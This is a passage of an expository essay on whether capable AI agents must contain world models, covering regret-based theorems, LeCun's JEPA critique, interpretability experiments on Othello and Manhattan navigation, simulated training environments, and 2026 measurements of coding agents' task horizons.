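| 0 | 0.0003 | 0.9997 | Whistle |
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.993 | Whistle |
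| 2 | 0.06 | 0.94 | Whistle |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.74 | Whistle |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.33 | Bell |

As the observer raises k, the agent switches from the whistle to the bell at k = 4. Dividing 4 by the five taps gives an estimate of 0.8. This is exactly right partly by luck, because a perfect agent would switch at the same point for any probability between about 0.69 and 0.87. An agent with 10% regret may pick the slightly worse option when the two are close, which widens the range to 0.67–0.88. More taps would narrow the range. The observer can build a model of the whole environment by repeating the procedure for every state, action and possible next state.

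Each tap adds two sub-goals, making the tap and getting the required result, and the opening signal adds one more. Five taps therefore make a goal of depth 11, and 50 taps make one of depth 101. If P is the true probability and P̂ the observer's estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition probability of 0.8, the numerator is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. With 10% regret and depth 11, the denominator is 10 × 0.9 = 9, so the error is at most √(0.32/9), or about 0.19. At depth 101, the denominator is 100 × 0.9 = 90, and the error is at most about 0.06. The estimate is therefore guaranteed to fall between about 0.61 and 0.99 at depth 11, and between about 0.74 and 0.86 at depth 101.

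An agent that performs poorly can still have a low error if it does so on long enough goals. For example, an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate has an error of at most 0.06 if it maintains that level for every goal up to depth 1,001.

The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If something happens 1% of the time, the error bound for an agent with 10% regret at depth 101 is 0.015, which is larger than the probability. Such an agent could treat the event as impossible and still stay within that bound. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that a generally capable agent understands rare accidents.

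Richens and colleagues also tried the procedure on agents trained in a small random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's main assumption. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This suggests the result can hold even when an agent isn't competent at every goal, at least in toy environments.

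### Why immediate goals reveal nothing

An agent that only ever has to get the right result on its next move needs to know which action is more likely to work, but not how likely each one is. Suppose it can move a ball by tapping it or by blowing on it. It should tap if tapping works 80% of the time and blowing 30%, and also if the figures are 20% and 10%. Someone watching it tap learns that tapping works better, but can't tell which pair of figures is correct.

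In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is perfect at immediate goals but has no guarantee for longer ones, its behaviour puts no limits on any single transition probability. The bell-and-whistle choice is more informative because it compares the frequency of the ball's movements with a number, k, and not just with the results of another action.

This also exposes a weakness in the "good regulator theorem" that Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. People often summarise it as showing that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. But the "model" in the theorem can be a policy that does the same thing in every state, which few people would call a model.

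### Randomness and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, as long as their regret is below 50%. The limit comes from the either-or goals in the proof. An agent that flips a coin between the bell and the whistle always gets at least half the best possible success rate, but the observer learns nothing from its choices.

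The same paper drops the assumption that the agent sees the whole state. Taken literally, its result covers even an agent to which every state looks identical, because the goals still refer to the true states. Such an agent can open with the bell or the whistle and then act at random until the required transitions have happened, without ever knowing that they have. It needs knowledge of the world only for the opening choice. If the goals refer to what the agent observes, the result fails, because an agent that always sees the same thing can perform perfectly while knowing nothing about the world. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if slow success counted for less than fast success.

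*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) concludes that when an agent sees everything, low average regret is enough to recover an approximate model of its environment, even without a worst-case guarantee. But real agents see only part of their surroundings, and people mostly give them goals that somebody can check. The paper's conclusion for such agents is more modest. Different hidden worlds can produce the same observations, so good performance no longer determines the full set of transition probabilities. The agent must still have a memory that distinguishes histories with different futures, at least where its goals depend on the difference.

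A related result helps show what that memory is for. Suppose a robot works in two buildings with identical lobbies, and the lift works in only one of them, so in the other it has to take the stairs. The robot can't tell from the lobby which building it is in, so it must remember something from earlier. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove that any agent that does nearly as well as possible in both buildings must reach the two lobbies with different memories. Under stronger assumptions, they show that the memory also contains enough information to predict the results of the agent's next action.

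### How general does the agent have to be?

A different objection is that the theorem describes an agent that can't exist. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that no single limit on regret can hold for all goals of unlimited depth if the agent is imperfect and chooses each action without randomness from the current state and goal. Intuitively, small shortfalls multiply. An agent that is 1% less reliable than the best policy at one step will have less than 1% of that policy's success rate on a goal that requires the step 500 times.

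This makes "accurate everywhere" an unrealistic description of what capable agents know, though it doesn't refute the original theorem, which sets a maximum depth. Lu and colleagues instead certify one transition at a time. If an agent does well on goals that isolate a particular transition, its model of that transition must be accurate, even if it is wrong about others. An agent that shops online needs to be right about logging in and submitting the order, but can be wrong about most other pages.

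They tested this in a maze with 625 positions. When they put a key and a door at transitions that had passed their check, the agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly ideal route. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed, it behaved erratically and often went round in circles. The check requires the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it, so it is better suited to a test environment than to the open world.

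An agent with only one goal needs to know far less. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) measure how much someone who initially knows nothing about an environment learns from seeing the best policy for a single fixed reward. They get n log m bits, where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions. With 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits. The environment itself has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, and a computer typically uses 64 bits to store one such number. The policy shows which action is best in each state and very little else. Harwood and colleagues also find the goals in the original theorem unnatural, which seems fair, since few people will ever ask an agent to make something happen at most 37 times out of 50, for example.

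AGI is general by definition, so these theorems require the most of it. It will also need more than a set of transition probabilities if its surroundings change. Richens and colleagues point out that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. For example, an agent in a fixed world can just learn that barometer readings and the weather are correlated, but if somebody might tamper with the barometer, the agent needs to know which one causes the other.

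*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper co-written by Richens, brings the theory closer to present systems. It proves that an agent that reliably carries out short instructions, such as "pick up the red block", across tasks must have a partial world model covering the actions that matter for those instructions. In table-top robotics tasks, the researchers used a language model to pick out the feasible actions and predict their results. Planning with this partial model earned higher rewards than planning with a full one, so a model that covers more of the world isn't always more useful.

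### LeCun's case against language models

None of this shows that an agent built on a language model can't acquire the world model it needs, but Yann LeCun thinks it can't. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports a July talk in which he said that language models are useful and handle sequences of symbols well, but will not lead to real intelligence. He has three main arguments.

One argument is that text carries too little information about the physical world. In talks, LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second. That comes to roughly 10^14 bytes, comparable to all the text used to train a very large language model. The child has also learned how objects fall, roll and break, which people rarely write down.

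Counting bytes is a crude way to compare the two. A person who looks at a wall for an hour receives billions of bytes and learns almost nothing, but can learn much more from a page of a physics textbook, which is only a few thousand bytes. People blind from birth receive almost none of this visual data and are just as intelligent, although they learn about objects by touch. Developers can also train language models on images and video. The argument is more convincing for physical skills than for programming, where much of the environment is already text, such as code, error messages and documentation.

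LeCun's second argument is against generating pixels, so it applies to Genie more than to language models. When a car drives past a row of trees, the positions of the other cars over the next second are fairly predictable and matter to the driver. The fluttering of the leaves is unpredictable and doesn't matter, but it takes up a lot of the picture. A model that has to produce every pixel must use part of its capacity on the leaves.

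Some pixel predictors also produce blurry images. If a falling pen is equally likely to land on the left or the right, a model trained to minimise its average squared error will draw a faint pen in both places. Diffusion models avoid this by generating one possible outcome at a time, but they still have to draw the leaves, so LeCun's complaint about wasted capacity still applies. That complaint counts against using a pixel generator as an agent's internal model. It is a weaker objection to using Genie to train agents, because an agent that sees through a camera needs pictures to practise on.

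### How JEPA learns without drawing

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposed JEPA as the alternative. It trains on pairs of related inputs, such as the present moment of a video, x, and a later moment, y. Training repeats these steps:

1. One encoder, a neural network, turns x into a list of numbers, s_x, which is its representation of x.
2. A second encoder turns y into a representation, s_y.
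3. A predictor takes s_x and estimates s_y. It can also receive an action, or an extra variable that stands for whatever x leaves undetermined.
4. The system measures the distance between the estimate and the actual s_y, and training adjusts the networks to reduce it.

No part of this draws y. If the leaves are unpredictable, the encoders can reduce the error by leaving them out of the representation.

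The encoders could also eliminate the prediction error without learning anything. Suppose the second encoder represents the ball on the table by its distance from the edge. After a tap, the true distance is 20 centimetres and the predictor outputs 21, so there is an error to reduce. If both encoders instead output zero for every picture, the predictor will always be right. Researchers call this collapse. LeCun prefers to prevent it by adding terms to the training objective that penalise representations for varying too little or repeating the same information. Meta's V-JEPA video models, which hide parts of a clip and predict their representations, prevent collapse by making the second encoder a slowly updated copy of the first. Training doesn't adjust this copy directly.

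A trained JEPA can plan if its predictor also takes actions as input. It encodes the present scene and a picture of the goal, predicts where various sequences of actions would lead, and picks the sequence whose predicted representation is closest to the goal's. Meta's researchers have tried this on robot arms with V-JEPA 2.

The main risk is that the encoder may discard something that a later task requires. For example, an encoder that ignores leaves may work for driving but not for raking them up. Pixel prediction at least rewards a model for keeping track of everything visible. Experiments are needed to determine which approach produces better agents, since the argument from wasted capacity can't settle it.

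### Do errors compound?

The third argument concerns how language models write. They produce an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and each token depends on the ones before it. LeCun has argued since 2023 that this makes long answers unreliable. If every step has an independent probability e of going irretrievably wrong, the probability that an answer of n steps is correct is

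(1 − e)^n.

With an error rate of 1% per step, only 0.99^100, or about 37%, of 100-step answers are correct. At 500 steps, less than 1% are. On this view, a better model only postpones the problem, since even with an error rate of 0.1%, the share of correct answers falls to 37% at 1,000 steps.

The arithmetic is right, but the assumptions are doubtful. Errors are not independent, because a model tends to make several on hard questions and few on others. If one in ten 100-step answers contains ten errors and the rest contain none, the average is still one error per 100 steps, but 90% of the answers are correct.

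Errors are often reversible too. A coding agent can run its program, read the error message and fix the fault. If it catches and repairs nine errors out of ten, an error rate of 1% per step effectively falls to 0.1%, and about 90% of 100-step tasks succeed. Proof-checking software can do the same job in mathematics, and both checks work because they don't share the model's mistakes.

In *Lost in Recovery* (2026), however, agents that operate ordinary computer programs struggled to recover from mistakes, and most did worse as the maximum number of recovery steps rose from two to ten. Extra steps help little if an agent doesn't recognise its mistake or know how to undo it. The formula is therefore a poor guide to tasks with reliable tests, but a better one when mistakes go unnoticed.

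Errors also compound in world models' rollouts, including JEPA's, not only in language models. Systems that plan with a world model usually limit this by taking one action, looking at the result and planning again, much as a coding agent does when it runs its program.

### Many ways to acquire an internal model

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path to general agents", and in their conference poster, *General agents need world models*, they recommend focusing on learning good world models. The conclusion follows from the theorem if "model-free" means having no internal model at all. The recommendation needs a further argument, because if every sufficiently general agent ends up with a world model, a laboratory that trains agents purely by trial and error will get one too, provided its agents become general enough. The theorem doesn't show whether building the model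 explicitly is faster or cheaper.

The proof shows that the agent's policy contains the information in a world model. The policy may have no separate part that makes predictions, and the proof doesn't require the agent to use the model for planning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* covers several ways of combining a world model with a policy, including systems that learn prediction and action jointly, and language models that serve as implicit world models.

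For an agent built on a language model, the theorem supports Greg Brockman's expectation that a capable enough system will have a real conception of how its world works, but not his confidence that text is enough to produce one. The "world" here is whatever environment the agent works in. AGI for computer work would need an accurate model of how programs, files and experiments respond to its actions, but might need to know very little about cups and tables, which AGI for all work would also need to know about.

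The theorem does not support the claim that someone must build a separate generative world model such as Genie. It establishes what a capable agent must have learned, and it would hold whether the agent learned from generated worlds, text, a physics simulator or a real kitchen. Practice in generated worlds might still be the cheapest way to teach an agent about physical objects.

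## Experiments on what language models know about the world

A language model that performs well may have learned how its subject behaves, or it may have learned many shortcuts that usually give the right answer. Quanta Magazine calls such a collection of shortcuts "bags of heuristics", rules of thumb that each fit some situations but don't form a consistent picture. A laboratory that relies on text and code is betting that its models will learn how things behave, at least in the subjects they work on. Researchers can test whether a model has learned this by reading its internal activity or by giving it tasks slightly different from its training. They have also trained language models to predict environments directly and measured whether this makes them better agents.

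### A board learned from lists of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap in a line. The training data recorded each game only as a list of squares, such as C5 or D6. It did not state that there was a board, that C5 is next to D5, or that discs change colour. After training, the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

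Memorization can't explain this, because the team trained another copy without any of the games that begin with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

To test whether Othello-GPT kept track of the board, the team used probes, which are small separate classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input. The probes classified each square as empty, black or white. The best one got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. The team then altered the activity so that the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. The model's predictions changed to match the altered board, so it was using this information to choose its moves.

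The successful probes were small neural networks, while simpler linear probes never got their error rate below 20%, so the successful probes might have been computing part of the board state instead of just reading it from the model. Neel Nanda and colleagues largely settled this in 2023 by showing that a linear probe works if it is trained to distinguish "my disc" from "the opponent's disc" instead of black from white. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the experiment to seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, and reported up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board.

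So a list of moves can be enough to produce an internal world model, without any pictures. But Othello is an easy case because its state is only 64 squares, each move has exactly one result, and the list of moves contains everything needed to work out the position. By contrast, a written account of an everyday activity, such as cooking dinner, leaves out most of what happened.

### Finding the way around Manhattan

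In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could learn a street map from directions alone. They wrote routes through Manhattan as a start, a destination and a series of turns, such as "north" or "south-west", and trained models to predict the next turn. They trained one model on the shortest routes between intersections and another on random routes. Both gave valid directions for about 99% of new trips, and the first found the shortest route 97% of the time.

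The team then introduced detours. Each turn the model chose had a 1% chance of being replaced by a random legal turn, as if the driver had found a street closed. (Quanta reported that 1% of the streets were blocked, which is slightly inaccurate.) The shortest-route model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. Its training routes average about 38 turns, so roughly a third of trips that long would include at least one detour. A single detour therefore seems to have been enough to make most of the affected routes invalid. With a 10% chance of a detour at each turn, fewer than 10% of routes were valid.

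The model trained on wandering handled detours much better. It gave valid routes 99% of the time when the chance of a detour was 1%, and 74% of the time when the chance was 75%. But when Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by its routes, it contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They concluded that even this model was very far from recovering the real street map.

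Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internals of the same models and reached a different conclusion about the one trained on random routes. They found that it has a very accurate internal map but sometimes misidentifies its current position on that map.

| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on wandering |
|---|---|---|
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 99% |
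| Valid routes with a 1% chance of a detour per turn | 69% | 99% |
| Intersections that researchers could identify from internal activity at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 99.6% |
| Street connections that they could recover | 23.5% | 89.2% |

The researchers also changed the internal signal for the taxi's position, which in effect moved the taxi to another intersection. For 94% of the intersections they tested, the model then chose the correct turn for the new position in more than half of the trials. A separate signal points towards the destination. When they removed it, the model still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant places.

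The model makes mistakes because it stores about 4,500 intersections as overlapping patterns of activity. The pattern for the taxi's current position weakens when the taxi has already made many turns and is still far from its destination, a combination that almost never occurred in training. Another intersection's pattern can then become the strongest, and the model picks a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's actual position. Artificially strengthening the correct pattern raised the share of test rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%.

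This explains the strange map, though the model is still unreliable. The directions can be wrong whether the model has a bad map or misreads a good one, but the difference matters to a laboratory trying to fix the problem. A model that loses track of its position needs training on long, awkward journeys and doesn't need to learn the city again.

The training data mattered more than anything else the researchers compared. A model trained only on efficient routes can predict most turns from common patterns, while one trained on many odd routes to the same corner has to keep track of where it is. This is an argument for simulated practice, because records of people doing things well contain few mistakes. It doesn't favor video in particular, since this model learned its map from random walks on a stored list of streets.

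### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

A model can also make excellent predictions from the wrong principles. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting stars. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, including in solar systems that were not in its training data.

The team wanted to know whether the model had reached these predictions through Newton's law of gravity, under which the force between a planet and its star is

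F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They gave the model some additional training to predict this force, then used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. It found a different formula in each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance at all. When the team gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law all five times.

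The team showed the model the true force at two points on each path in the test. Without this, the test might have been unfair, because a light planet's path reveals almost nothing about its own mass. A pebble and a planet in the same orbit move in the same way, although the force on the planet is far greater. Since the masses stay fixed along a path, the model only had to work out the effect of distance, but it still failed.

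Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be from the shapes of their orbits, decades before Newton used gravity to explain those shapes. A model trained only to predict the next position therefore doesn't need to learn the law of gravity, much as the theorem on general agents doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate goals. Vafa and colleagues found something similar in Othello. When they trained models to output the whole board, the boards often contained errors but still allowed exactly the right set of next moves.

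The result casts doubt on the idea that a language model will discover the laws of nature just by predicting sequences. The same doubt applies equally to video generators, which also learn by predicting what comes next.

These experiments used small networks trained on one kind of data, whereas the training text of a commercial language model covers Newton's law thousands of times. So the same study also tested three commercial models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions and ten of the force values, without being told that they were forces, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the answers were poor. The models could surely have stated Newton's law if asked, so they probably failed to recognise that it applied. The trial covered only five solar systems, and all three models are now out of date.

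The 2024 study found similar evidence in logic puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle about three people in three seats when the clues determined the answer. But when two different sets of clues left the same seating plans open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible. It scored 0.21 out of 1 on the test of whether it treated such cases alike.

### Training a model to predict what programs do

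Developers can train a language model to predict its environment rather than rely on a world model emerging. *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) describes Code World Model, a language model that Meta trained partly on records of running programs. Most models learn programming from finished code, but Meta's records also show the value of each variable as the program runs.

A short function might set y to 1 and then, for each of the numbers 0, 1 and 2, add y times that number to y. Under the textbook definition, the function's variables are the state and each line of code is an action.

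| Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|
| Set y to 1 | y = 1 |
| Add y × 0 | y = 1 |
| Add y × 1 | y = 2 |
| Add y × 2 | y = 6 |

Meta collected records like this from more than 120 million functions. It also collected 3 million sessions in which AI agents worked on faulty software, reading files, changing code and running tests. To measure the effect of each kind of data, Meta trained smaller models that differed only in the last seventh of their training. It evaluated them on CruxEval, where a model predicts what a short function will return, and SWE-bench Verified, where an agent tries to fix 500 real faults in software projects.

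| Data in the last part of training | Correct outputs on CruxEval | Faults fixed on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data and code changes from GitHub | 44.6% | 18.6% |
| The same, plus records of running programs | 73.9% | 18.4% |
| The same, plus agents' sessions | 74.5% | 22.1% |

Training the model to predict what programs do, line by line, made it far better at those predictions but no better at fixing software. One likely reason is that an agent repairing a program can run it, so predicting the output accurately helps little. Predictions should help more where trials are slow, as in machine-learning experiments.

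The agents' sessions did help, by 3.7 percentage points, or about 18 more faults out of 500. But Meta's model could have improved by imitating the agents rather than by predicting the environment. The sessions came from larger language models, and Meta trained its model to predict both what the agents did and how the computer responded.

### Simulating a computer in words

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) goes further and uses a language model as an agent's environment. The agent types a command, and this world model writes what a real computer would display. It can simulate seven kinds of environment, including a command line, a search engine, an Android phone and a desktop computer. It represents the phone and desktop screens as structured text lists of buttons, menus and other items. The team at Alibaba trained the model on more than 10 million recorded interactions with real systems.

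*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) shows how a language model can simulate an environment consistently. Its instructions to the model include "You are the environment" and require it to read a stored record of the session's state before deciding what an action changes. Anything the model has already revealed, such as the contents of a file, must stay the same. The same kind of written record would show whether a door in a generated world was locked, and a text world has no images that could conflict with the record.

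In some experiments, the Qwen team trained an agent inside a simulation run by its world model, then tested it in real environments. In others, the team first trained the agent itself to predict how environments respond, without any practice at acting in them. The agents in this table are versions of the same mid-sized Qwen model.

| Extra training | Test | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
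| Practice in simulated office and computer tasks | QwenClawBench | 47.9 | 55.0 |
| Practice with simulated software tools | Tool Decathlon | 32.4 | 31.5 |
| The same, with instructions that control the simulator | Tool Decathlon | 32.4 | 36.1 |
| Practice at searching invented worlds | WideSearch | 34.0 | 50.3 |
| Learning to predict environments | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 33.3 | 39.6 |
| Learning to predict environments | SWE-bench Verified | 64.5 | 67.9 |

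Practice in the simulator didn't always help. With software tools, it made no useful difference until the team gave the simulator the contents of the hidden databases and specified which difficulties to create, such as an error halfway through a job. The quality of the simulator also mattered. When an ordinary Qwen model simulated the environment for the office tasks, the score on QwenClawBench didn't improve.

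In the search experiment, every fact was made up. In one invented world, 430 people have moved to Mars by 2030, and the simulator writes news articles and statistics to match. An agent can't answer questions about this world from memory, so it has to learn to search. The simulator also kept complete answers out of its search results, which forced the agent to open the pages. After this training, the agent scored 50.3 on real web searches, against 45.6 for an agent trained on a live search engine. The agent from the invented worlds opened more pages, while the other had learned to rely on the short extracts in the results.

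This shows that an agent can learn better in a simulation than in the real environment, even when the simulation is far from accurate. On the Qwen team's own benchmark, a judge compared the world model's predictions with real output and scored them about 59 out of 100 overall, but only 38 for search. An exact copy of a search engine would have given the agent the same easy extracts as the real one.

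The gains from learning to predict are harder to interpret. The Qwen team compared the trained agent with the same agent before training, not with one given an equal amount of other training, so extra practice at reasoning might have produced part of the gain. But there is some direct evidence that prediction helped. On command-line tasks, the share of the agent's explicit predictions that came true rose from 70% to 78%. In one task involving a mail server, the trained agent correctly predicted that a change to the delivery settings would fail, because the server rejects unknown recipients before it reads those settings. It fixed the list of recipients instead. The untrained agent expected the server to read the settings first, and it ran out of time.

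These results support the view that agents benefit from world models, including models that generate practice environments. They also weaken the case that AGI for computer work requires generated video, because generated text serves the same purpose in the environments where such an agent works.

### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

All these models could draw on training data about their subject. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a test in which a player has to build a world model from scratch, using unfamiliar turn-based games on a coloured grid, without instructions. In a simple invented example, one key moves a blue square, and touching a yellow tile opens a gap in a wall. The player must discover both facts by trying things, work out that the aim is to get through the gap, and plan a route. The score depends on the number of actions the player takes relative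 to the number a person takes.

When the test appeared in March 2026, people could solve all of its games, and the leading AI models scored less than 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. Astra's two scores differed by 30 points because of the software around the model, so a low score on such a test may partly reflect how the model was connected to the game.

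This is the best evidence so far that systems built on language models can form a new world model when they need one. It counts heavily against the idea that they can only repeat patterns from text. But we can't tell from the scores what the models had practised on, and some of that practice may have been in simulated games. The games are also much simpler than a physical environment. Their states are small grids, nothing happens between turns, and a player can see the exact result of each action, so a model could master all of them and still be unable to predict how a physical object, such as a wet plate, slides.

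AI agents can also write world models as separate programs. In *AutoWorldModel-Bench*, coding agents based on OpenAI's Codex-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 received a basic world model for one of eight games and tried to improve it with a fixed amount of computing. They succeeded in 63 of 64 sessions, usually by changing the training or prediction method rather than only adjusting settings. This is limited evidence that automated research could later supply better world models. However, a basic model is fairly easy to improve, and the agents worked from exact lists of the objects in each game, so they did not have to recognise those objects in pictures.

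### Mistakes in seeing

Google researchers tested 18 leading models for *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026), which contains 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual questions than with written ones.

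The 73% is a share of the mistakes, so it doesn't mean that models misread most pictures. The researchers also built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so it is a poor guide to how often models err in ordinary use. But the result fits with the successes in text, because a model that misreads a picture starts from the wrong state and will give the wrong answer even if it understands perfectly what happens next.

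Developers building AGI for computer work can avoid some errors in reading images by giving agents a screen's contents as text, as the Qwen team did. A robot in a kitchen has no such text to work from, so it will need better vision. Generated video could provide more scenes for training, but correcting a model's mistakes also requires an accurate record of what each image shows. A game engine can supply that record with every image, whereas Genie produces only the image.

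## The record of AI in coding and AI research

Coding agents improved quickly through 2026 without generated worlds, both on tests and in researchers' everyday work. This suggests that AI doesn't need such worlds to get better at computer work. There is much less evidence for the next step in the argument, that automated research would then produce better world models and robots.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

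OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), dated 18 November, estimates how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human help. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these success rates:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
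| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had done on the shorter ones in March.

The type of task mattered at least as much as its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users.

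This gap makes the trend harder to interpret because, as OpenAI cautioned, researchers may have changed what they delegate. If a fifth of the tasks are monitoring and the rest are serving code, the overall success rate is 36%. If researchers then learn what the agents are good at and shift to an even split, the rate rises to 52% even though the agents have not improved. The trend could also understate improvement, since researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder work.

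Researchers' heavy use of the agents suggests they find them valuable. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day at list prices, 62% more than in September, though some of that increase may reflect a switch to more expensive models. In a survey, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the agents, though the choice was hypothetical. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI still describes people as central to AI development.

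### How long a task can AI finish?

METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on software tasks, gives the same tasks to AI agents, and fits a curve relating each agent's success rate to the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it should succeed half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person takes, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task in much less than 12 hours.

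*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives a time horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019), about 2 hours for OpenAI's o3 (April 2025), and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out ten months after o3. The seven months in the title is an average over many years. Progress has been faster lately, with the horizon doubling about every four months between o3 and Opus 4.6.

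Anthropic has since released stronger models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest update, from 20 November, which includes tasks that are more open-ended and much longer than those in the original set. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement.

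The figures in hours are rough. In March, METR (2026) estimated that errors in the human times could be inflating the leading models' horizons, and that correcting them might lower the horizons by about 30%, with a range of 0 to 60%. A 12-hour horizon would then be about 8 hours, and possibly as few as 5. Equal proportional increases in the horizon also don't always represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Models could therefore pass quickly through that range. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is much harder than going from 3 minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases.

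Work inside the laboratories also seems to be harder than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation of METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizon for 1 September is 26.7 hours. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons are about 12 and 9 minutes.

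This comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The 26.7 hours comes from converting scores on a different index of model ability, not from a METR measurement. Tasks that nobody could finish as described also make an 80% threshold harder to reach. If one delegated task in ten is like that, an agent has to finish 89% of the others to reach 80% overall.

Even so, the 12-minute figure is consistent with OpenAI's other figures. If agents finish 80% of 12-minute tasks, 46% of three-hour tasks and 35% of six-hour tasks, their success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer and reaches 50% at roughly two hours. Such agents can do a lot of useful work, but people have to check nearly all of it.

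### Contests in mathematics and programming

By 2025, language models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and had solved hard problems from the International Collegiate Programming Contest. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* attributes such successes to practice that takes few resources and quickly shows an agent whether each attempt worked.

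Mathematics and programming were already easy to practise, so these successes did not depend on generated worlds. But contest problems are unusually well defined, because organizers choose problems that have answers and judges can tell whether a solution is correct. Much of AI research instead consists of deciding which question to ask and running an experiment whose result may be ambiguous.

### Why code is an easy environment to learn in

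Reinforcement learning has driven the recent gains in coding and mathematics, Newsroom America reports, because a computer can check the answers. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, describe a common version of the method. The agent makes several attempts at the same task, and the environment gives each attempt a score, r. The training program then compares each score with the average for the group of n attempts:

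A_i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_n)/n.

Training makes an attempt of that kind more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose an agent tries four times to repair a program and only the first repair passes the tests. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their average is 0.25, so A_i is +0.75 for the first attempt and −0.25 for each of the others. If all four fail, every A_i is zero and the agent learns nothing. Training therefore needs tasks that the agent can already do some of the time, and very many attempts.

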